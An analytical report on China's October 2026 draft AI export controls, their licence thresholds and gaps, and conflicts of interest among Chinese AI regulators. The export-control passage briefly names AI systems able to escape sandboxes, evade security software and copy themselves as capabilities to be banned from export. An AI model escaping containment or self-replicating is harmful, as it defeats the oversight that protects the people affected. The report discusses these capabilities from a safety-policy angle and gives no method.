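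Export controls are the rules that come closest to addressing dangerous capabilities. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of controlled exports, 23 of them in AI. Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since that day, although the list was still a draft.

Exporters could not send some kinds of AI abroad at all. Colville's summary of these includes systems that are very good at writing and running malicious code, getting past security software, escaping from a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) and copying themselves. Others would need a licence. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a large model falls into this group if it meets any one of three conditions:

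- Its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, use or safety.

No released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October, and the largest had used about a fifth of that amount. Four, including Kimi K3, had passed the second. The top-ten rule is the vaguest, because the draft doesn't specify which rankings count and rankings often differ.

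China's commerce ministry said its proposed AI export controls were meant to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). In Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a ministry spokesperson warned that terrorists or criminals could use such technology to attack critical infrastructure. ChinaTalk interprets the rules on large models as mainly protecting intellectual property, and those on hacking and sensitive data as mainly about state security. That seems the better reading, since a model's size is a poor measure of how dangerous it is.

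The draft export list has gaps as a safety check. It applies only to sending a model abroad, so a company could still launch the same model in China, and foreigners could use it through an app or programming interface without a licence. Technology that is already public is exempt, which gives developers a reason to release their largest models before the list becomes final. But the ban on exporting strong hacking systems would have a useful side effect, because to know whether it applied, developers would have to measure their models' ability to hack and copy themselves, which no other Chinese rule requires.

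Open-weight releases would probably continue. The ministry has promised "automatic" licences for open-source technology, which would let a company export as soon as it had registered. Colville notes that automatic licences for goods usually take ten working days, and that no procedure yet exists for technology. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and the steps for open release by 22 October, six days after the announcement, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). The newspaper's source was a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, which had an interest in reassuring foreign customers.

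### Is the oversight too loose or too tight?

The argument that release has outpaced oversight is strong for dangerous capabilities and weak for content. Chinese regulators had binding rules for generative AI nine months after ChatGPT appeared, sooner than most governments, and have since added rules on labelling, emergency reporting and companion chatbots. But nearly all of that effort goes into controlling models' output, and companies can release a new model's weights with even less scrutiny than a chatbot gets. This gap matters more each year as models get better at hacking.

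Others complain that the checks are too heavy. L-squared argued that confused and overbearing rules were seriously holding back the spread of AI in China. That claim looks weaker now, given how quickly chatbots have spread since. The checks still burden small firms and foreign companies, which may have to redesign a product to pass. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) objects instead that political requirements are increasingly part of the design of AI systems. Faster filing would not change that, and might make it easier for the state to apply those requirements to more products.

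The government can also use its power to delay releases for reasons unrelated to safety. Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese-founded agent start-up, in December 2025, and Chinese officials forced the companies to undo the deal. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is allowing open releases while making clear that it can stop them. Colville similarly argues that the ministries could slow down the automatic licences whenever they wanted. Developers who know this may go beyond the published rules to avoid annoying officials.

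A third worry is that the bodies promoting AI also regulate it. The National Development and Reform Commission, which coordinates AI Plus, helped issue both the Interim Measures and the ethics rules. The industry ministry helped set up the national AI fund and now oversees AI ethics. Provincial authorities organise many of the expert reviews, and some of them own shares in AI companies. Beijing, for instance, invested in Zhipu. DeepSeek is now partly state-owned as well, according to Graylin and colleagues. An official who delays such a company's model could reduce the value of the state's investment.

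The internet regulator has less of a conflict of interest, because it mainly controls content and its officials would get the blame for a politically embarrassing chatbot. Governments that promote an industry can also act against it after a visible failure, as China did when it suspended new robotaxi permits in 2026. The conflict probably matters most for harms that haven't happened yet, because the drawbacks of delay are obvious and nobody can point to a victim.

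A general AI law could assign testing for dangerous capabilities to a body with no adoption targets and no shares in the companies. Merits & Tree reports that in July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission said it would speed up work on a general AI law. The commission, which is also responsible for spreading the use of AI, would then be helping to write the limits on it.
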